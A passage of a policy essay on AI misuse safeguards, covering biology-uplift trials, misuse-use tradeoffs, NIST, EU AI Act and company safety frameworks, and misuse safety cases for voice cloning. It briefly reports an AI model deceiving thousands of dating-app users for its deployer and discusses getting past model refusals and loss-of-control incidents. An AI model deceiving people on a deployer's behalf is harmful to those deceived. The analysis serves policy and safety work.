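*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI adds for beginners. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks to work, without instruction, on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial gives some idea of what such classifiers could prevent.

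Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

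When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide range of uncertainty, from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which makes it weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The models are also more than a year old, and Anthropic no longer rules out that its current models could meaningfully help with dangerous biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find and equip.

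AI helped much more with planning. In a study that AISI describes, non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. The two results suggest that by 2025 AI had made the written work much easier but the manual work only slightly easier. If so, restricting written help may prevent little harm until novices can also do the manual work, for instance with better guidance or automated equipment.

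Even a small increase in the chance of success matters if the harm would be enormous. Suppose that 100 people try to make a weapon that would kill 10,000, and that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success without AI. On average, 0.1 attacks would succeed. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, it would add 0.04 attacks, or 400 deaths on average. A restriction that prevented a third of this extra harm would save about 133 lives on average. Nobody could confirm that from the historical record, because there would be no successful attack about nine times in ten, with or without AI. (All of these numbers are invented except the 1.4, which Hong and colleagues estimated for a single laboratory task.)

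### When a restriction is worth its cost

Restrictions also block legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose estimating it with two ratios. The value ratio compares the harm from all misuse with the benefit of all legitimate use:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

The targetedness ratio measures how much more the restriction affects misuse than legitimate use:

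targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

(One sentence in the paper inverts this definition of targetedness, but the formula and the rest of the argument need this version.) If the two ratios multiply to more than 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, not counting the cost of building and running it.

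The filter described earlier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one request in 10,000 is malicious. If no blocked users find a substitute, the filter is worthwhile when a malicious request does at least 105 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. If 70% of the blocked malicious users find a substitute and no honest users do, that threshold rises to about 351 times.

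Honest users can switch tools too, so a restriction harms them less. If 70% of them also find an equally good substitute, the threshold falls back to 105. The filter then prevents less harm but also does less damage. Restrictions work worst when criminals can get around them more easily than everyone else can. This is plausible in cybersecurity, since a gang can use any model it can download, while a hospital may need months to approve one.

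The ratios also help explain why Anderljung and Hazell reach different conclusions about different tools. DeepNude does more harm than good, so they consider it "a blessing, not a curse" if a restriction makes the whole app worthless. The benefits of a drug discovery model, however, may far outweigh the harm from its misuse, although researchers have shown that such a model can also generate a list of more than 40,000 toxins.

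The researchers built that model with public data and software, so a capable person could build a substitute. Anderljung and Hazell would still restrict access to such models because poisonings are hard to stop at a later stage, and scientists with a good reason to see the toxic results could apply for approval. For phishing tailored to a particular victim, they expect keeping logs to help more than blocking text, because a company can use the logs to investigate users who repeatedly produce suspicious messages.

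These estimates are only as reliable as their inputs. Companies can count the requests they block, but they largely have to guess the average benefit of a legitimate request and the number of misuses they never notice.

### Do restrictions fail once a capability spreads?

The case against relying on restrictions is that they work only while the capability is hard to get elsewhere. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. If attackers can download such a model, stricter rules on Claude or ChatGPT may mainly inconvenience the people who follow them, including the defenders who need help most.

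The case for restrictions is that many people won't look for another tool, and that those who do will lose time or get a worse one. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. It was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI.

Spam filters are an encouraging precedent. They have never stopped determined spammers, but Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies hadn't invested in anti-spam technology. The comparison isn't exact, because a spam filter protects the recipient whichever tool the spammer used, while a filter on one company's model doesn't protect anyone from content made with other tools.

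Delay gives defenders time to prepare, which is why AISI measures the lag in cybersecurity. If defenders fix nothing in that time, the delay only postpones the attacks. If defenders with access to the best closed models fixed 10% of the remaining security holes each month, they would fix 27% in three months and 47% in six.

A published fix can help an attacker if users don't receive it quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Stricter filters on closed models wouldn't have prevented this, but getting updates to users sooner would have left less time for an attack.

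Both arguments are right about some harms. Tools for phishing, quick voice clones and fake nudes have already spread, so restrictions on any one service can deter opportunists but will stop few determined people. Advanced hacking is different because the best substitutes are still months behind, and getting the better tools months earlier would help attackers a lot. Biology is harder to judge. AISI reported in October that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training by somebody else might undo it.

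### The data that would settle it

Companies could estimate the share of misuse they catch by having testers open accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse without warning the enforcement team, then counting how many of those accounts the team catches. The estimate would be reliable only if the testers behaved like real attackers, including careful ones.

Comparing the accounts found by two different methods could also give a rough estimate of the total number of malicious accounts. Anthropic uses both automated systems and human investigators. If the systems found 600 accounts, the investigators found 400, and 200 of those were found by both, the estimated total would be 600 × 400 ÷ 200 = 1,200. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but careful criminals probably escape both, so the true number would be higher.

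To measure substitution, researchers need data from outside the company that adds the restriction. Police and security firms could record which model, if any, the attacker used in each case they investigate. Researchers could use such records to study the effect of the stricter consent check for cloned voices that Speechify introduced in its API in September 2026. If fraud with Speechify's voices falls and fraud with other tools rises by the same amount, the check has only moved the fraud to other tools. If the total falls, some of the blocked people gave up. One company's effect on the total might be too small to detect, so researchers would learn more if several services tightened their checks at once.

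The release of a powerful open-weight model is a test of whether restrictions on closed models were holding attackers back. If they were, attacks that need the new capability should increase soon after people can download the model. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biology tools from limited information. If they can, people would have another way round access controls.

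A new laboratory trial could measure how much the substitutes help novices. It would compare novices who have only the internet with others who also have the best open-weight model, a closed model with its safeguards, or the same closed model without them. The difference in performance between the last two groups would show how much the safeguards limit novices. The difference between the open-weight group and the group using the closed model without safeguards would show how much novices lose by having to switch to an open-weight model.

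Such a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual one-sided test. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group, and their trial took eight weeks of daily laboratory sessions.

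## What do current safety standards and evaluations say they cover?

Most current safety documents cover deliberate harm involving weapons and hacking. Fraud, harassment and surveillance get less attention, and hardly any documents deal directly with organisations that deploy AI to do harm. These limits usually appear in a scope statement, which sets out the harms, actors and conditions the document covers.

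### NIST's draft on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, gives voluntary guidelines on the risk that people will deliberately misuse large AI models. It is a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the US agency for technical standards. The draft names weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sexual images of children, and intimate images of real people who haven't consented. It leaves out accidents and counts only the risk a model adds to what already exists.

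The draft is mainly for the companies that first develop a model. Its shorter advice for deployers, app stores and others assumes that they want to prevent misuse.

The draft uses a 2023 executive order's definition of a covered model, which includes only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The first Stable Diffusion models had about one billion, so the draft leaves out a tool that many people have used to make fake intimate images, even though it lists such images as a harm. The Institute acknowledges in a footnote that people can also misuse smaller, specialised models.

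The Institute warns that following the guidelines "cannot guarantee that actors will not misuse a foundation model", and that developers have few ways to test whether their safeguards are adequate in real conditions.

AI 800-1 has probably stalled. President Trump revoked the executive order days after the second draft came out in January 2025. The consultation closed that March, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still had NIST processing the comments in December 2025. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. It has kept working on related subjects, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in November on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for AI.)

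Other recent US guidance deliberately excludes misuse. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning that neither its operator nor an attacker directed them. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network on a criminal's orders doesn't meet that definition. The definition makes sense for laboratories worried about losing control of their own agents, but a company that reported no control incidents could still have criminals among its customers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report the following month, is broader and includes harms from misuse.

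### Does "reasonably foreseeable misuse" include deliberate abuse?

The EU's AI Act uses a phrase from product safety, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as using an AI system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended ..." but that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behavior" or from interaction with other systems (quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

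The definition doesn't mention motive, so its plain wording includes deliberate abuse that the provider (roughly, the system's developer) could reasonably have expected. Fraud with cloned voices now certainly qualifies. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss the phrase as part of the Act's response to malicious actors.

Specialists don't always use "foreseeable" that way. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses it for non-hostile behaviour, such as relying on a chatbot's bad medical advice, and treats deliberate exploitation as a security matter. A provider could therefore argue that an elaborate fraud is an attack on its product and falls outside the phrase. The Act's wording seems to support the broader reading but doesn't expressly settle the matter.

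Even the broader reading has limited effect, because the phrase matters mainly for high-risk systems, whose providers must assess foreseeable misuse. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An ordinary voice-cloning tool is unlikely to qualify. Providers of high-risk systems also need to address only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

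The definition is weakest when the provider acts in bad faith, because misuse means use outside the intended purpose and the provider decides what that purpose is. If a company builds an app for undressing people in photos, a pupil who uploads a classmate's picture is using it as intended, so the definition does not count this as misuse.

The EU has closed part of this gap. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU approved in June 2026, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or sexual images of children. The ban applies regardless of what the provider claims the product is for.

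### Who has duties under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules on misuse apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. These companies must test their models, reduce the systemic risks they find and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives the details. It specifies four systemic risks:

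- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

Gardhouse and colleagues think these categories include large-scale scams and disinformation campaigns run by AI agents. It is harder to see how they would include a man's use of a chatbot to harass his former partner, which can ruin someone's life but isn't a systemic risk.

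A powerful model can also fall outside these duties if it isn't classed as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Act's ambiguous text and the Commission's narrow guidelines together seem to exclude ESM3, a model for designing proteins, despite concern that such models could make biological weapons easier to develop. The Commission could partly fix this by changing its guidelines, which aren't binding.

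The EU AI Act's rules on misuse are much weaker for deployers, the organisations that run a system, than for providers. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act addresses misuse "only indirectly" at the deployment stage. Deployers of high-risk systems must take measures to use them according to the provider's instructions. The Act also bans some manipulative and exploitative uses, and it requires deployers to be open about deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. These rules address particular abuses but don't require deployers to look for new ones.

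Suppose an employer deliberately uses a hiring system to reject older applicants, although the instructions forbid it. The employer would be breaching its duty under the Act, and probably discrimination law too. But someone would have to find out, and the employer controls most of the evidence. The duty works better for employers that would follow the instructions if they read them.

Even this duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so a European version of Lakana 360, the surveillance platform in Mali, might never have to comply.

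### ISO standards and a public benchmark

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for identifying and handling AI risks, not that a particular product prevents a particular harm. A company could follow the process carefully and still accept a risk to strangers.

Auditors nevertheless use the standard when they look at misuse. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which organises risks for AI audits, has a "Security and Misuse" category that includes intentional harm. It links this category to ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 15 of the AI Act, among other documents. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work. This protects deployers from attackers, but it doesn't protect people from a deployer who uses a secure chatbot for fraud.

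Benchmarks are narrower because they have to turn a harm into test questions. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has twelve categories, including violent and non-violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate and privacy. These cover a wider range of everyday harm than most company frameworks do.

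However, the test uses single prompts. A good grade is evidence that a chatbot responds well to one hazardous message, but not that it would notice a harmful project spread over many ordinary ones. The messages from the fake dating profiles would probably have looked harmless if tested one at a time.

### How bad a harm has to be

Leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind announced version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) reports that the leading frameworks track misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with the risk that a model escapes human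 control. Google's framework also covers harmful manipulation.

A company that tests a model against such a framework can say, for example, that the model doesn't give novices serious help with biological weapons. Readers may take this to mean the model is safe, which is a much broader claim.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definitions of severe harm below, which show the scale of harm the frameworks cover. Meta has since revised its framework.

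| Company | Harm the framework aims to prevent | Would a wave of AI fraud count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if the losses were enormous |
| xAI | Mainly events with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | No, however large the losses |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition | Unclear |
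| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from scams | Yes, if the model would "uniquely enable" it |

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025. Even if AI had caused all of those losses, they would be less than 2% of $200 billion, the smallest sum that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Meta's framework is an exception because it names fraud, but its "uniquely enable" condition is hard to meet when fraudsters have other tools.

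Surveillance and harassment fit thresholds like OpenAI's even less well, because their worst effects are hard to express in deaths or dollars. Lakana 360 could help a government silence its opponents without reaching such a threshold.

The companies have a reasonable defence, since they wrote these frameworks for catastrophes and deal with fraud and harassment through usage policies, filters and bans. OpenAI and Meta also publish criteria for choosing which risks to cover, such as whether a harm is plausible, severe and new. But Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains why the risks it leaves out fail those criteria.

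System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often include wider tests, such as whether a model refuses to write threats, but coverage is uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of model cards with recorded AI incidents, which found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved to study what companies tell investors. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. When an AI system had failed or been attacked, companies mentioned that kind of risk in their filings 67% of the time. For "social system harms", such as damage to democratic processes, the figure was 2%.

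The law partly explains the gap. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so they have to disclose harm to strangers only if it could cost the company money. The undisclosed share also depends on how finely the researchers sort risks, falling from 50% to 42% when they use seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones.

Some documents at least make the omission visible. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company's coding agent. The safety case separates harm caused by human malice from all other harm. It sets the probability of unacceptable harm from malice at less than 1 in 20,000 but leaves the argument for that figure to a separate misuse safety case, so readers can see that the figure has no support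 yet.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

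Several of the weaknesses concern scope. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded certain risks. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on processes for finding new kinds of risk. A company that tracks only the dangers it has already listed may be slow to notice customers misusing its model in other ways.

None of the companies set a measurable target for how well its safeguards should work, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past a model's refusals. xAI aimed for its models to "robustly" resist manipulation and requests for help with "highly injurious" uses. Stelling and colleagues objected that xAI didn't define "robustly" or describe the attackers it had in mind or their resources.

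Those details determine what the promise means. Safeguards that specialists can defeat in six hours may be "robust" if the company only wants to stop casual misusers, but not if it wants to stop a well-funded criminal group.

Vague wording may also make the frameworks harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A regulator could easily show that a company had missed a target of 1%, but would find it much harder to show that a safeguard wasn't robust.

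The grades call for some caution. They measure what companies wrote, so a company with good practices and a thin document would score badly. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and scoring involved judgement. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% overall, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the grading, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

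### Was NIST's scope too narrow?

In 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two American nonprofits, criticised the first draft of AI 800-1. That draft explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).

CDT and Data & Society argued that people can cause these harms deliberately. They cited an experiment in which researchers interfered with how a model chose its words until it would answer malicious requests, including a request for a video game that rewards violence against minority groups. They warned that leaving such cases out of a document about misuse would suggest to developers that misuse against marginalised groups mattered less.

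They also thought that developers couldn't manage the listed harms separately from discrimination. Fake intimate images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, and automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ+ people. If a tool for detecting fake intimate images made similar mistakes, it would work poorly for some of the people who most need it.

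The Institute doesn't seem to have answered them directly. It published the second draft after feedback from more than 70 experts, according to NIST. The new scope clause no longer names bias, discrimination and hallucination as exclusions, but it doesn't add them to the listed harms either. It refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, for the risks it doesn't address, apparently on the view that one document needn't cover everything.

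A hiring model that is biased by mistake calls for different tests from a model that could help somebody make nerve gas. But that is a poor reason to leave out deliberate discrimination, which is misuse in any ordinary sense of the word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, has a longer list of misuses that includes fraud, large-scale disinformation and violent crime alongside weapons, cyberattacks and intimate images.

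### Safety or security?

In November 2026, Singhal argued that AI companies present security measures as safety. The criticism relies on ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Singhal describes security as enforcing a policy that its owner wrote.

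By these definitions, the company frameworks look more like security. The developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for instance, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", which Meta itself determines.

Singhal adds that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, whereas the frameworks mostly concern the model. In the dating apps, for example, Claude could have stayed below every threshold for weapons and hacking while it deceived thousands of people on the studio's behalf.

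The strongest objection, in Singhal's view, is that the frameworks already assess deployment risks and the harm that remains, and make people in the company responsible for them, which would make it reasonable to start from what the model can do. Singhal accepts that starting point and agrees that safeguards on the model are necessary, but replies that the developer still makes the final judgment on its own work. Singhal is arguing about what to call these measures and leaves open how well they work.

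One can also object to the definitions, because engineers often use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against adversaries, as *AI Safety vs. AI Security* does. On that usage, a filter against bioweapons is a security measure no matter who judges it, and calling it one is not a criticism. The British government similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

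Singhal's better point is about who decides which risks are tolerable, and it holds whichever word people use. Independent auditors would help only if they could question the company's list of risks as well as its test results, because an auditor assigned to check the biology threshold has no reason to look at a dating app.

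## How can a standard state truthfully which harms it prevents?

A standard can be truthful about the harms it prevents if it specifies the harm, the people it is expected to stop, the conditions it relies on, and what can still go wrong. A claim such as "robust against misuse" specifies none of these, so many readers will assume the standard prevents more than it does.

A full scope statement has seven parts:

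1. the harm, meaning what happens and to whom
2. the actor, with their skill, money and time, and whether they are a user or the deployer
3. the route through the product, meaning every feature that the claim covers
4. the assumptions that must hold for the safeguard to work
5. the evidence, from tests or from the design itself
6. the residual harm, which remains even when the safeguard works as designed
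7. the date or event after which the claim lapses

Whether a standard can truthfully claim to prevent a harm often depends on who is trying to cause it. Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty safeguards he assessed already have a technical basis in commercial use. But these readiness ratings assume a cooperative deployer and a user of low or medium capability. He therefore treats each rating as a claim about a specified adversary, since a filter that is adequate against a teenager can be inadequate against a state.

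The first step in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to turn a usage rule into a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with a model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. A company can satisfy the rule by publishing it, but it needs evidence to claim that it meets the requirement. The institute also wants developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, because people keep finding new ways past them. A claim that was true at launch can become false even if the product doesn't change, so it needs an expiry date.

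### Rewriting the claim for a ticked box

Suppose that a service advertises that it "prevents unauthorised voice cloning", and that its only check is a ticked box. On four services that Consumer Reports tested, a declaration of this kind was all it took to make a clone, whether or not it was true. "Unauthorised" is misleading too, since the service never learns whether the speaker authorised anything. The box may still do some good, because a careless customer might read it and ask the speaker. A truthful statement would keep that benefit and drop the rest:

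> Before cloning a voice, customers must declare that the speaker has agreed. This may stop customers who hadn't realised they needed permission. It doesn't stop anyone willing to make a false declaration, however little skill or money they have. The company doesn't contact the speaker or compare voices, and it hasn't measured how many customers change their minds at this step. This statement covers all cloning on the website and through the API. It expires after 12 months, or sooner if the company changes the check.

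Admitting the lack of evidence matters because readers might otherwise assume that somebody had tested the consent checkbox. In an advert, the company could shorten the statement to "asks customers to confirm that they have the speaker's permission", which sounds much less impressive than the original but accurately describes what the customer has paid for.

### Rewriting it for a live voice match

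A live match supports a stronger claim. Suppose that the service displays a new phrase, gives the customer five attempts to read it aloud, and compares the recording with the voice sample. The company recruits 300 testers, and each tries to clone a different stranger's voice by using their own voice or old recordings of the stranger. None succeeds. (The service and the results are invented.)

| Part | What the company could truthfully state |
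|---|---|
| Harm | Somebody copies an adult's voice on this service without that adult taking part |
| Actor | A customer who has recordings of a stranger, but neither the stranger's help nor a synthetic copy of the voice |
| Route | All cloning on the website and through the API, with no quicker option that skips the check |
| Assumptions | Each phrase is new; the system matches other people's voices as well as those in the test; staff are equally strict when they verify a voice by hand |
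| Evidence | No successes in 300 independent sessions of up to five attempts, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 1% |
| Residual harm | Customers who pass with a synthetic voice; speakers who agree under pressure; uses the speaker never agreed to; fraud in the customer's own voice; clones that predate the check; cloning on other services |
| Lapse | After 12 months, or as soon as the company changes the matching system, adds another way to clone a voice, or learns of a new way past the check |

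The short version might be "stops customers from cloning a stranger's voice using only old recordings". A podcast host could tell from this that the check offers some protection against listeners, and someone with an abusive partner could tell that it might not protect them.

The easiest part of such a statement to get wrong is which route it covers. ElevenLabs uses a live voice match for professional clones but accepts a declaration for quick ones. A true statement about its professional clones would therefore mislead anyone who thought it described the whole service.

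### How much 300 clean trials can show

The figure of 1% comes from a short calculation. Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of getting past the check and that the trials are independent. The probability that all *n* trials fail to get past it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*

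| Trials without a failure of the safeguard | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But if people like the testers made 100,000 attempts a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 stolen voices. One success in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

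A trial should be the same unit that the claim is about. A customer gets five attempts at the phrase, so the testers should count a whole session as one trial. If they counted each attempt separately, 300 clean attempts might come from only 60 sessions, and the bound per session would be about 5%.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten testers who each try 30 times provide weaker evidence than 300 people who each try once, because a weakness might affect only one kind of voice, and the ten might not include anyone with that voice. Ren's chatbot experiment had a similar problem because it reused three pictures of one person.

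The bound doesn't cover fraudsters who adapt, no matter how many trials the company runs. It applies only to attempts like those in the sample, and fraudsters don't choose methods at random from that sample but switch when one fails. If one of them finds a method that works every time and shares it, the success rate among fraudsters could quickly rise from below 1% to nearly 100%, even though the 300 clean trials were recorded correctly.

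A company can hire skilled testers who adapt as a fraudster would. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that testers who seek out difficult cases can't use them to estimate average performance. Finding one group of cases in which the system performs badly is enough to show that it isn't robust, but a system that passes a set of targeted tests may still not be robust.

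Zhou and colleagues propose testing two opposing claims together. One is that the system performs well enough on every group of cases above a certain size. The other is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which it doesn't. Evidence against the second claim means the system has passed this audit. It supports a general claim of robustness only if the auditor can find any weak group that exists.

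The auditor measures the evidence by betting on the result of each case, starting with one unit of money. If the claim under test is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. An auditor who rejects the claim only at 20 units can therefore choose cases along the way and stop at any time, and the chance of rejecting a true claim stays at or below 5%. In some of the experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

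The condition about size limits what a pass can tell us about misuse. If the auditor measures size by share of ordinary use, an attack that nobody has tried yet has a size of zero, so a pass wouldn't cover it, even from an excellent auditor.

### Safety cases for misuse

An argument has to connect the tests to the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts with this argument. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

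Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer claims that its assistant, with safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold. The claim covers novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks working towards a large-scale harm, so it doesn't cover a well-funded group.

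The developer gathers the evidence in three steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to the harm.
2. Paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add.
3. The developer estimates how many novices would persist for that long.

The expected harm per year is:

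risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The harm the assistant adds is the risk with it minus the risk without it. Safeguards reduce the total by making each stage of the work take longer.

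Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice using the assistant without safeguards would reach a 10% chance of success after 40 days, and that getting past the safeguards would take another 60. If half of all novices would work for 40 days but only one in 20 would work for 100, the safeguards reduce the share who reach that 10% chance from 50% to 5%. They would prevent a good deal of harm even though a patient person could defeat them. A claim like this is more useful than calling the safeguards "robust", because readers can check and dispute each number.

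The developer also promises to correct the deployment within a month if the risk is heading above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden discovery of a method that defeated all the safeguards, and in their example the risk took three months to cross the threshold. One month was therefore fast enough, but they chose that deadline arbitrarily, and the three months depend on the values they used in the simulation.

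That margin exists because the novice needs weeks or months of help. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Voice fraud is one such threat, because a quick clone is ready in seconds and a fraudster could call hundreds of people before the company's month was up.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. Much of their evidence is expert judgement.

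In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases more broadly, saying that developers rely too heavily on tests shortly before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in a test. In their view, a safety case should follow a system from early development until its retirement.

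A voice-cloning system's design can be evidence of what it prevents. Hugging Face's consent gate makes the clone from the consent recording itself, so the company doesn't need 300 trials to rule out a mismatch between the speaker and the clone. It would still need tests to find out whether the voice reading the consent statement was synthetic.

### When one safety case relies on another

The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is for a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. If RobotCorp changes the model version, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions,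 the agent may only propose code until it passes validation again.

The claim also lacks much of its support, because half of the permitted risk is for human malice and nobody wrote the misuse safety case meant to justify that half. If the true risk from malice were 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be more than ten times the stated maximum, however well RobotCorp handled everything else.

The researchers had reasons to limit a 12-week exercise, and they stated that it left out misuse. They also conceded that in a real project, this omission might mean the team had chosen the wrong risks to study. When they compared their case with official guidance on human insiders, they noticed that they hadn't considered an agent helping an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems.

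They ran into a related problem when they tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the model. The safety case covered Google's internal use and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. They want developers to publish the conditions under which a claim holds and what the customer must do to keep it true. The same approach would help with voice cloning. A developer whose claim depends on start-ups collecting consent should tell them so, and a start-up that doesn't collect consent shouldn't repeat the claim.

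### A consent standard that lists its limits

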